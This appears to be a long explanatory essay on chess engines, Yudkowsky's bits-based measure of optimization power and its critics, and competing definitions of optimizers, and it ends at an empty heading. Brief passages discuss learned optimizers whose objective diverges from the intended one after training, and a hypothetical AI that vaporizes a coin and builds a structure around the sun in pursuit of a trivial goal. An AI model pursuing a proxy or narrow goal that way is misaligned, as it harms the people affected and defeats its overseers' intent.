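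Hoekenga quotes Kasparov as saying in 1989 that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people, which he thought impossible. In 1997 Deep Blue beat him and could do none of those things. It was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a bad indicator of intelligence. Hofstadter said that he had been wrong about chess. The Harvard Crimson's *Groping Toward Humanity*, from May 1997, went further and took computer scientists' refusal to call Deep Blue intelligent as a sign of how much the field had learned since it chose chess as a goal.

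On The NewsHour, Dennett accused Dreyfus of moving the goalposts, saying that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus replied that in 1965 he had only reported that no computer could *yet* play even amateur chess, and that he had always regarded chess as a formal game that computers could in principle master. If that is accurate, he had not changed his position.

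However, a critic who draws this lesson after every success can never be proved wrong. Dennett therefore asked Dreyfus to name in advance some tasks that Cog, a robot then being built at MIT, could never do. Dreyfus answered that Cog would not understand natural language if it followed symbolic rules, but that he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons should not be intelligent.

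This prediction has held up rather well. The programs that now handle language fluently are neural networks trained on examples, not systems of hand-written rules. They don't simulate a brain either, so their success neither refutes Dreyfus nor fully vindicates him. Machines have also met other standards proposed in that period. In the 1996 New York Times article, the forecaster Paul Saffo suggested Go as the next "arbitrary measure", and machines have long since mastered it.

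### Withdrawing the word once the mechanism is known

A different commenter in 2009 offered a psychological explanation for why the standard for intelligence keeps changing. In this account, we call something intelligent when it triggers a built-in detector for minds, and the detector stops responding once we understand the thing mechanically. A thermostat might look intelligent to someone who had never seen one, but not after they had opened it. AI will therefore always lose the label "intelligent", because its builders understand what they build. Dennett suggested something similar on The NewsHour, saying that we would be very impressed by Deep Blue's intuitive powers if we did not know how it worked.

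Kasparov's Time article *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* describes how Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no immediate return in their first game in 1996. Kasparov considered this an extremely human move and said he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that the machine had calculated six moves ahead, to the point where it won the pawn back, so in its calculation the move sacrificed nothing. This reassured him, though he asked whether a move could be intelligent when he played it and not when a computer played it for different reasons.

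But Kasparov had also learned of a limit on what the machine could do. A player who gives up a pawn on general principles can do so in positions where nobody can calculate the outcome, while Deep Blue apparently needed to calculate that it would win the pawn back. Kasparov says he went on to exploit such weaknesses. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening, and the machine could not match the position with those in its database and failed to find a good plan. An explanation that shows an ability is narrower than it seemed is a good reason to think less of that ability.

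The theory also has exceptions. Simon, McDermott and Dennett all knew how Deep Blue worked and were still willing to describe it as thinking, or as slightly intelligent. At most, understanding how a machine works makes some people less inclined to call it intelligent.

Anecdotes cannot separate the two effects, but psychologists could do so by showing people the same games and explaining to only some of them how the program chose its moves. Everyone would also need to know exactly how well the program plays in every kind of position, so that the explanation could not change what they expected of it. If those who heard the explanation still rated the program as less intelligent, the mechanism itself would be the reason. That would not show they were mistaken, because on the process view people should consider the mechanism. They would be mistaken only if they treated *every* explained mechanism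 as disqualifying. McDermott's argument implies that, by that standard, people would no longer be intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

### The mathematicians' version

Mathematicians are now having a similar argument about AI that solves famous problems. In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, understanding.

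The medallists' complaint is closer to McCarthy's than to Searle's, since they were not denying that the systems are intelligent. McCarthy had valued chess programs for what they could teach people about thought, and protested when winning became the goal. Similarly, the medallists value solutions for the understanding they bring, and protest that companies are pursuing solutions for their own sake.

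The standard of valuing a proof for its methods is older than AI's success, so critics who apply it to AI are not simply moving the goalposts, even though mathematicians have always given prizes and fame to people who solve famous problems. In his 1996 message comparing chess with mathematics, Dubuque wrote that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem mattered for its methods and not for the bare fact that the theorem is true. He thought the proof of the four-color theorem, which relied on a computer to check many cases, had added a single bit of information to mathematical knowledge. Human mathematicians had devised that proof, so he was applying the standard to people as well as machines.

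## Measuring optimization in bits

Most of the arguments over Deep Blue were about how it found its moves. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power instead depends only on how unlikely a result at least as good would have been without the system. Yudkowsky gave a first version in *Optimization* in September 2008 and developed it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

The calculation starts from a preference ordering over all possible outcomes. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, including that one. Then divide the total number of outcomes by this count and take the logarithm to base 2:

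OP = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

With eight equally likely outcomes, a system that achieves the best one scores log₂(8/1), or 3 bits. The second best scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits, the fourth best scores 1 bit, and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so a system that scores 20 bits achieves an outcome in about the top millionth.

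If some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, probabilities replace the counts:

OP = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good)

Here P is the probability without optimization. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, mattmacdermott (2023) recommends this version because its meaning is clear. A score of 2 bits means the default chance of doing this well was one in four.

### Why forty moves are not 200 bits

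Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves, ranked from best to worst without ties. Choosing the best move counts as log₂ 32, or 5, bits of optimization, and choosing the second best counts as 4.

In practice many moves tie. If we rank them only by whether they win, draw or lose under perfect play, and eight of the 32 win, each of the eight scores log₂(32/8), or 2 bits. If all 32 win, each scores 0 bits. A move scores the full 5 bits only when every alternative gives a worse result.

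A chess player wants to win, and all wins rank equally, so the score in bits for winning a game depends on how often random moves would win it. If random moves would beat a certain beginner once in a thousand games, beating that beginner is worth about 10 bits. Finding the best of 32 moves 40 times in a row would score 200 bits if the player wanted that particular sequence, since there are 32^40, or 2^200, ways to make the 40 choices. Shannon's estimate that random moves would beat a grandmaster once in 10^75 games makes that win worth 249 bits, which is more than 200 presumably because the estimate allows for longer games.

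Adding up the scores for individual moves can also rank a loser above a winner. Suppose one player makes the best move 39 times, then makes the second-best move once and allows checkmate. That player scores 199 bits. Another player makes the second-best move every time, but each is almost as good as the best, and wins with 160 bits. A player who moves at random would average 1.32 bits per move, or about 53 bits over 40 moves, without optimizing anything.

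Ranks show which move is better but not by how much. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, a 2024 post, points out that if we have only ranks for the steps of a process, we can pick out the worst, middle or best rank, but we have no justified way to add the ranks.

Bits add up when a system pursues separate goals that do not affect one another. If it hits a one-in-four target in one task and a one-in-eight target in another, the joint result is one in 32, which is 2 bits plus 3 bits, or 5 bits. The bits from wins in separate games against separate opponents add up this way, but the bits from moves within a game do not, because each move determines which choices come later.

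An engine's total number of bits therefore keeps growing as it plays more games, even though the engine gets no stronger. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested calling the amount exerted on one occasion "optimization pressure" and reserving "optimization power" for the system's expected average.

### The same score for every method

A move gets the same score in bits whether Stockfish finds it by searching millions of positions, a tablebase already contains it, or a grandmaster recognizes it at a glance. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called the measure "behaviorist" for this reason. But Yudkowsky did not equate the score with intelligence, which in his view also depends on the resources a system uses.

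Yudkowsky applied the measure to Deep Blue in the comments on his first post. He said that Deep Blue was a more powerful optimizer than Kasparov, and that it would be a mistake to compare Kasparov with the programmers. The programmers made a fixed effort and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still had to steer each game to a win. This is a good answer to the claim that Deep Blue's *optimization* belonged to its programmers, but it does not answer the same claim about intelligence.

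*Measuring Optimization Power* also offers an explanation of why people say that machines have made no progress towards intelligence. People tend to treat whatever they can do without effort as the starting point, so a solution that seems obvious to them also seems likely. They then give a machine little credit for finding it, even if a chimpanzee never could. This may explain why a robot that walks across a room doesn't impress people. It explains much less about chess, because hardly anyone who denied that Deep Blue was intelligent thought its moves were obvious.

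Yudkowsky also wanted the score to serve as evidence, since a result that would be very surprising without an optimizer suggests one exists. A commenter objected that this repeats a familiar mistake in statistics, because it ignores how likely the result would be with an optimizer. Suppose an unknown opponent is either a random mover or an engine that always plays the best move. The opponent has 32 moves available and plays the second best. A random mover would do at least that well only one time in 16, but the opponent must still be the random mover, because the engine would have played the best move.

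### Exhaustive search

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, objected that if we ignore the evaluations, time and resources used, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. He didn't see the point of a measure called "optimisation power" on which a brain-dead algorithm gets full marks.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied to him in *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong discussion from May 2012. Armstrong argued that the measure already accounts for the resources a system uses, because it scores what the system actually achieves and the world imposes deadlines. For example, an AI scores zero if people are going to smash it in a year unless it produces something, and it spends that year on an exhaustive search it doesn't finish.

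Tyler accepted that his objection was "largely ineffectual" but said that somebody still had to specify the limits, since ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would get different scores. Armstrong answered that this is a problem only when scoring an algorithm in the abstract, because a particular system, with its code, hardware and power supply, has a definite score.

The chess clock sets a deadline of this kind. A machine that tried to search the whole game would run out of time before making its first move. But the clock limits only calculation during the game. An engine can use tablebases that took months to compute, and none of that time counts against it. Armstrong's reply therefore works against exhaustive search during the game but not against exhaustive search done in advance.

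### Easy targets

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, raised a different objection to the first post. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if there is no slope or the slopes are misleading. Another commenter, Phil Goetz, gave the example of searching for the point closest to zero. Adding more points and dimensions raises the score for finding it but doesn't make the problem any harder.

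Yudkowsky replied that how hard a problem feels depends on who is solving it. The Newton–Raphson method, which solves equations by repeatedly improving a guess, was once a brilliant innovation and is now routine. To a sufficiently good programmer, writing Deep Blue might be as easy as writing a few lines of arithmetic, yet the program would win just as many games. He therefore wanted to distinguish between a problem's difficulty, the optimization power exerted on it, and the intelligence used to solve it.

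One commenter suggested converting hard search spaces into easy ones to compare them fairly. Legg pointed out that sorting all the points by desirability would do this, but that whoever did the sorting would already have solved the problem.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made Legg's point with two tasks that each require a system to output 10 million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. In the second, the digits must form a sound file of a nice song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, although a few lines of code can achieve it. The second task is much harder but counts for fewer bits, because many more strings make nice songs. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short program for it. It would be the harder task for someone who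 could only guess whole strings and learn whether each was right.

A participant in the 2012 discussion compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true. Measuring optimization in bits can give both tasks the same score because a random guess can be equally likely to solve either one. However, every calculator can subtract, while no known method solves the second kind of problem efficiently in general.

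Yudkowsky's position is consistent, but it gives up his original purpose for the number, which Legg reminded him was "to quantify the power of a mind". Legg also pointed out that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get an enormous score. One example is the machine that plays Nim perfectly by counting binary digits. If random moves beat a given opponent as rarely in some large game of Nim as in chess, this machine scores as many bits per win as a chess engine. The bits measure how rare the result was, and we need to know much more about the problem before we can infer anything about the system that solved it.

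### Longer lists of outcomes

Tyler also complained that the score often depends mainly on how many possible answers we list. For someone compressing the human genome, he said, it probably makes no difference whether the list includes every program under one gigabyte or every program under ten. But the second list is vastly longer, so the same solution scores many more bits.

The score in bits depends on how many outcomes were possible, even when the result is the same. Suppose a machine has to print a whole number, and smaller numbers are better. It prints 0. If its printer has room for 10 digits, there are 10^10 possible numbers, and the machine scores about 33 bits. If the printer has room for 20 digits, the machine scores about 66 bits for printing the same 0.

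We can avoid this by giving long answers a lower probability. If each number length is half as likely as the length one digit shorter, printing 0 is worth 4.3 bits with either printer. Another commenter proposed comparing systems only on the same list of outcomes, which also helps. Chess players in the same position share a list because the rules determine the legal moves.

A short list causes the opposite problem. In another comment's example, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a vast structure around the sun to power its efforts to make sure the coin is gone. Since the coin already had about an even chance of avoiding heads, the AI scores at most 1 bit. Anyone who used bits to judge how dangerous an AI is would badly underestimate this one.

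### Solved checkers

In answering a similar objection about the shape of the space, Yudkowsky mentioned the program that plays provably correct checkers. By the objector's reasoning, he wrote, checkers now requires no optimization power, because a computer can solve it as deterministically as water runs downhill. He meant this to show that the reasoning was wrong, but some readers took it as his own view. One argued that producing a solution can take optimization even if the solution is already known. Another defended a weaker claim, that optimization might be useful for checkers but not required.

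Yudkowsky then clarified that he considered the checkers program an optimization process. He called it the most powerful one possible for checkers from the normal starting position, though not necessarily the most efficient. He considered it irrelevant whether the program was deterministic or provably correct.

"Maximally powerful" is a slight overstatement, because Schaeffer's team solved checkers only in the weak sense. Their proof guarantees a draw, which is the best any player can do against a perfect opponent. But a program that relied on the proof alone might only draw against an opponent who makes mistakes, where another player would win, and so score fewer bits.

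### The missing baseline

All of these scores depend on what would have happened "in the absence of optimization", and it is often unclear what that means. For a chess engine that wins a game, several baselines seem reasonable:

- If we count a win, a draw and a loss as equally likely, the win is worth log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits.
- If we imagine random moves in place of the engine's, and the opponent is a grandmaster, it is worth 249 bits by Shannon's estimate.
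- If we imagine that there is no engine at all, nobody makes its moves and its clock runs out. It then has no chance of winning, so the win is worth infinitely many bits.

The second baseline is the most natural for chess, because the rules define which moves the engine could have made. Outside games, we have to imagine the same world without the system, even though the system may have changed much of it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that finding the right default probabilities is basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this already contains most of the information we wanted from the measure.

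Another commenter there worried that the score depends on the observer's knowledge. If we understand a system completely, nothing it does surprises us, so it would seem to have no optimization power. Someone replied that the relevant surprise is what we *would* feel if we believed there was no optimizer, so learning how the engine works does not lower its score. This answers the worry but makes the choice of baseline even more important.

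### Gambles

The measure has another problem when a system can make good outcomes more likely but can't guarantee them. Suppose the eight outcomes from the first example have utilities from 0 to 7. A system with an even chance of achieving the best outcome (3 bits) or the fourth-best (1 bit) averages 2 bits. A system certain to achieve the second-best outcome also scores 2 bits, even though its expected utility is 6 rather than 5.5.

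If the utility of the best outcome rises from 7 to ten trillion, the gamble becomes far better than the certain second-best outcome. But the ranking of the outcomes has not changed, so both still score 2 bits. Treating every gamble as a separate outcome does not help, because there are infinitely many gambles. If we spread the baseline probability evenly over them, the chance of getting the best outcome with certainty is zero, so its score is infinite.

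Yudkowsky recognized in 2008 that gambles require a utility function, not just a ranking. He proposed counting the possible *plans* whose expected utility (the probability-weighted average) is at least as high as the chosen plan's. This ranks gambles sensibly, but it needs a baseline for all possible plans, which is even harder to choose than one for outcomes.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes including utilities in the formula. Each utility is measured from the worst outcome upwards, and the formula uses the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose a win has a utility of 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and by default the player wins 20 percent of games and draws 30 percent. The default expected utility is 0.35, of which wins contribute 0.2, or 57 percent. A win then counts as 0.8 bits of optimization, compared with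 2.3 bits if we use the ranking alone.

The flaw is that an outcome that never happens can change the score. Adding one with a utility of −100 and a probability of zero brings the win's score back to 2.3 bits. By the post's formula, such an outcome raises the score towards the one based on ranks, although the post claims it can make the score arbitrarily low.

It also considers a proposal by the AI researcher John Wentworth, who showed how to convert any utility function into a probability distribution so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing a quantity in bits. But each extra unit of utility counts as one extra bit. Doubling every utility value therefore doubles the number of extra bits, so the proposal does not provide an independent scale.

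### The impossibility result

A follow-up in August 2023 asked whether any formula could do better. It assumes a finite number of outcomes and compares two sets of probabilities for them, p by default and q if the system takes a certain action. It asks for a score that depends on p, q and the utility function u and meets six conditions:

1. Small changes in p, q or u never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number does not change the score.
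3. Adding the same number to all utilities does not change it either.
4. The score is zero if the action leaves expected utility unchanged.
5. An action with higher expected utility always has a higher score.
6. If an action chooses at random between two others, its score is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities.

The second and third conditions are there because utility, like temperature, has no natural unit or zero point. Leaving aside the case where all outcomes are equally good, the result is that a score meets all six conditions if and only if it has the form

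OP = c × (expected utility under q − expected utility under p),

where c is a positive factor that may depend on p and u but not on q, varies continuously, and cancels out any change of units.

The proof starts from the sixth condition, which makes the score an average of numbers attached to the individual outcomes. The fifth condition requires those numbers to rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two scales that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their unit and zero point. The fourth condition fixes the zero point, so only the unit is left to choose.

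One possible unit is the gap between the best and the worst outcome. For the chess player above, an action that raises the expected result from 0.35 to 0.8 scores 0.45 in this unit, which is just the improvement in points per game. This measure no longer uses a logarithm or the size of a target.

The theorem shows which scores meet the first six conditions. It becomes an impossibility result only with a seventh, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", which has no exact definition. A cleverly chosen c might still reveal something that expected utility does not, so the follow-up treats the theorem as only moderately strong evidence against finding a useful measure that meets those six conditions.

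Yudkowsky's measure fails the first, fourth and fifth conditions. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees a utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of 0 or 4 and scores higher, averaging 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2.

The follow-up suggests giving up the sixth condition instead. Its alternative measures the smallest change to the default probabilities that would reach an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. In a game without draws, raising the chance of a win from 25 to 50 percent scores 0.19 bits. The measure meets the other conditions and gives no credit for wasted effort. But guaranteeing a win in that game scores infinity under the distance it uses, which is awkward for a measure that should apply to tablebases.

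### Work since then

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimizer without measuring optimization. Their optimizer is anything that turns the default probabilities of outcomes into new ones, given a value for each outcome and a number k for its optimizing power. At k = 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, the expected value never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on outcomes with the highest possible value.

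In the main example, an optimizer multiplies the default probability of each outcome by e^(k × value) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If eight equally likely outcomes have values from 0 to 7, the probability of the best one rises from 12.5 percent at k = 0 to 63 percent at k = 1 and 86 percent at k = 2.

We cannot use k to compare a chess engine with a grandmaster. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling k. Cross and colleagues also allow an optimizer that achieves the best outcome whenever k is above zero, so a tiny k can mean perfect play. They don't need such comparisons because they are studying what happens in the limit when an optimizer pursues values that differ slightly from ours.

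Some later measures include the resources that Tyler wanted to count. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define the search efficiency of a living thing as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the resources a random walk would use to those its own search uses. A living thing that reaches its goal with a thousandth of the resources of a random walk scores 3. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar environments, counts how many actions they need. On either measure, two systems that reach the same result can get different scores.

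## Which systems count as optimization processes

A score in bits measures how rare a result was, not whether an optimization process produced it. A ball that rolls into a valley also reliably ends up in one of a few places, yet most people wouldn't put it in the same category as Stockfish. Some criteria for distinguishing optimization processes from other systems depend on how we predict a system, and others on what happens inside it or how it responds to a disturbance. Nobody has found a definition that everyone accepts, and *Defining optimization*, an online guide by the research group Dovetail, lists finding one among the group's core research problems.

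### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 thinking of a process as optimizing when it is easier to predict from its goals than from its exact internal state and actions. An opponent of Deep Blue can easily predict that it will win, but not its moves or the final position. In billiards, by contrast, nobody can normally predict where the balls will stop without working out all the collisions.

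We can predict that a much stronger chess player will win without predicting its moves, even though the moves determine the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains this with Stockfish 17. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, but no human player can work out everything that follows from them. So when a much stronger player like Stockfish makes a surprising move, such as giving up its queen, we suspect that we have missed something about the position, whereas we would suspect a beginner of blundering.

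This criterion goes back to Dennett, whose own example was a chess computer. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three "stances" that an opponent could take to predict the machine:

- From the *physical stance*, the opponent works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. For a whole game this would take a hopeless amount of work, but it is the right stance for breakdowns, such as when nobody has plugged the computer in.
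- From the *design stance*, the opponent follows the program's instructions and assumes that it runs as designed.
- From the *intentional stance*, the opponent assumes that the machine has certain goals and information, and asks what the most rational move would be.

Dennett called something an intentional system if people can explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The predictions work the same whether or not it "really" has them. He thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A person can take the intentional stance when playing the machine and the physical stance when repairing it. Anyone can also refuse to take the intentional stance, Dennett wrote, and "accept its checkmates".

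In Dennett's example, the opponent tries to predict the machine's moves, whereas in Yudkowsky's, the opponent predicts only the result. An opponent has to find a rational move before predicting it, and Dennett acknowledged that this fails if the computer is better at finding such moves. People playing Stockfish can still predict who will win, but often not how. The intentional stance can also fail if the machine plays less rationally than its opponent assumes, as when Kasparov resigned a drawn game in 1997.

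### Any behaviour fits some preferences

Yudkowsky also stated the criterion in terms of message length. Suppose you send a friend the results of your 100 games against Stockfish. If your friend considers wins, draws and losses equally likely, the message takes about 158 bits. If you first explain what the engine aims for and how strong it is, your friend will expect it to win nearly every game, and the results will take very few extra bits. Describing the engine as an optimizer is worthwhile if the explanation takes fewer bits than it saves.

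A description of a coin that always lands heads could save bits in the same way. *Measuring Optimization Power* therefore adds a second condition, that there is no better description that leaves out optimization. We can say that the coin always lands heads without saying that it *wants* to. "Stockfish always wins" is a less adequate substitute for describing the engine's preferences, because an engine avoids stalemate, which is a draw, when it is winning but plays for it when it is losing. Knowing its preference ordering lets us predict both, even in positions nobody has played before.

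The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in a comment that we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of *some* preferences unless we narrow down which preferences are possible. We could say, for instance, that a stone on the ground prefers to lie exactly where it is. Hanson added that this did not seem to be much of a problem in practice. Yudkowsky replied that the preferences have to yield predictions in advance, or at least make some outcomes more surprising than others. Most things that we usefully call optimizers also keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations. We can therefore infer a chess engine's preferences from some games and test them on others.

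The prediction criterion still depends on who is predicting. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance for humans, because it could model our brains like the moving parts of a machine. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan considered it a defect, and objected in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) that the criterion fails when we have a program's source code and can compute what it will do. Stockfish's code is public, so anyone can predict its moves by running an identical copy with the same settings, but that seems a poor reason to stop calling it an optimizer.

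One reply is to count the cost of a prediction as well as its accuracy, since the second copy has to carry out the whole search. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, found that this cost matters when they turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. The observer starts with even odds, watches the system and computes

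P(agent) = G ÷ (G + D).

G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and D is the probability of that behaviour averaged over the possible rules. If G is one in a thousand and D is one in a million, the probability that the system is an agent is 99.9 percent.

In one version of Orseau and colleagues' method, each extra bit in a rule's description halves the rule's weight. But "search the whole game and play the best move" is a short rule for perfect chess. If the weighting ignores computing time, describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, so the distinction between agents and devices becomes weak. They therefore also consider a version that gives less weight to slow rules.

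### Bottle caps and livers

Filan mainly criticized a definition based on results, under which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. A water bottle's cap meets this definition, because the water would probably evaporate or spill without it. But the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

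Filan conceded that the cap does not count by Yudkowsky's prediction criterion, since describing it as a rigid object is simpler. He gave his liver as a second example. Without it he could not live or earn money, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do to raise his bank balance. The liver is also complicated enough that a simple mechanical description is difficult. Still, it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

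The definition can also exclude real optimizers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In a chess version, Stockfish might win a game without help while a second engine was ready to take over and win if it failed. Stockfish's presence would not have made a win any more likely, even though it was clearly working towards one.

Filan concluded that a better definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm. Ideally, people could then tell from a program's code whether it was an optimizer without running it, since running it might be dangerous.

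### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. The paper discusses the example of a bottle cap, which somebody optimized to hold water but which does not optimize anything itself.

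*Risks from Learned Optimization* also offers an answer to Hanson's worry. It defines a system's *behavioral objective* as the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize. Even a bottle cap arguably has one, but it may be nothing more than "behave like a bottle cap". The paper focuses on the objective that a system actually uses in its search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines optimizers by their internal workings because two systems can behave alike in training and differently afterwards. In the paper's example, a program learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes where all the doors are red. It may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and nobody can tell which from its behaviour until it enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

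Stockfish counts as an optimizer on this definition, but it optimizes the score from its evaluation function, whereas its goal by the prediction criterion is to win. A position can score as a win without being winnable, as in Regan's drawn endgame, which an engine scores as a win.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the danger that concerns them, powerful optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that both avoided his counterexamples and could be checked by examining a system's mechanism.

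### Returning after a disturbance

A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms. It would keep the water in under far more circumstances than an ordinary cap could, even if people tried to remove it. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* by this kind of robustness. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances along the way.

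Flint illustrates this with a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly changes x by a small step that reduces (x² − 2)². The first step changes x to 1.004, and x eventually settles near 1.4142. If somebody changes x to 3 while the program is running, it still returns to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

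The code in Flint's essay does not work for every initial guess, although Flint says that any number would do. A guess of −1 leads to −1.4142 instead of 1.4142, and a guess of 100 makes the steps grow without limit. The basin of attraction is therefore smaller than Flint claims, but the program still fits the definition.

Flint also applies the definition to physical objects. A ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from many starting points but cannot get past a barrier. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. Bouncing billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap is not one either, because it only keeps water in the bottle and does not bring back any that escapes.

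The definition applies to whole systems, so Flint declines to say whether Filan's liver is an optimizer. He compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". The liver's owner and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, but it may have no particular part that does the optimizing.

A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it a new starting point. The reviewer also thought the definition was too broad for discussing AI risk, because it would cover the spread of bacteria and runaway global warming.

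### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI researcher who had helped Filan come up with the bottle cap example, thought the word "optimizer" covered two kinds of thing. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes both by example and says he has no precise formal definition of either.

A *selection* process can try out many options, get feedback on each and output the best it has found. Only the final output matters, so bad attempts along the way do no harm beyond the time they take. A *control* process gets only one course of events. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to adjust its flight as it goes and cannot go back and try another path.

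Optimization is easier to measure for selection, because the program lists its options and we can compare its choice with a random one. For control, we have to imagine what else might have happened, so we again face the problem of finding a baseline for the score in bits.

A chess engine does both selection and control. It is a controller in the game because it cannot take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among many possible continuations. Demski says putting a search inside a controller is the best way people know to build very powerful controllers. He also thinks systems start to resemble agents before they reach that stage. Plants, for example, achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes them.

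### Six cases

The table shows how the criteria apply to six systems. The tablebase is a simple program that plays from stored results, the searchless network is Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, and the factoring program uses trial division.

| System | Prediction | Internal search | Robust convergence | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Control, with selection inside |
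| Tablebase | Yes, for someone without the table | Barely | Yes, within its range | Control, with options evaluated in advance |
| Searchless network | Yes | Barely, or unknown | Mostly | Control |
| Factoring program | Borderline | Yes | Weakly | Selection |
| Thermostat | Borderline | No | Yes | Control |
| Ball rolling into a valley | No | No | Weakly | Neither |

Demski discusses chess engines and thermostats, Orseau and colleagues discuss thermostats and a similar network, and Flint discusses the ball. Most of the other entries apply the definitions to cases their authors did not consider.

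A tablebase stores the results of positions, so a program that plays from it has to look up the position after each legal move and choose the best. Taken literally, this is a search through options for one that scores high on a represented objective, but it is only one move deep. Demski calls a single pass like this a filter, the most basic kind of selection. Anyone who wants to exclude the tablebase therefore has to say how much search is enough, and whether the system includes the months of computing that produced the tables, which did examine every possibility.

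The **searchless network** also scores each legal move once and plays the highest-scoring one. Its layers may contain a deeper search, but the evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network does not settle whether they do. The prediction criterion is easier to apply. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, contained a network that played well without tree search. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is a much shorter description.

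Flint says a similar network that identifies faces in pictures is not an optimizing system. A chess network differs because it acts on the same board repeatedly, so the network and the board together can move towards a win despite the opponent's replies. The entry is only "mostly" because Ruoss and colleagues' network sometimes fails to finish a won game.

A factoring program that uses trial division is a clear case of internal search, but the description of its mechanism ("try each prime in turn") is about as short as the description of its goal. It also recovers from some disturbances but not others. If somebody sets it back from 41 to 5 while it is factoring 9,991, it still reaches the factor 97, but if somebody moves it forward to 101, it has passed the square root and stops without finding a factor.

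We can describe a thermostat as a device that starts heating below a certain temperature or as an agent that keeps the room near that temperature. Orseau and colleagues place it on the "knife edge" because the two descriptions are about equally simple. The thermostat stores a target temperature but does not compare different ways of reaching it, so it does no internal search.

We know that balls roll downhill, so we can predict that a ball will end up at the bottom of a hill without mentioning a goal. The ball still looks rather like Deep Blue, because we can predict where it will end up even though we may be unable to predict every bounce. For a rock sliding down a slope, *Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends the physical stance, which gives very precise predictions.

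### Measuring goal-directedness

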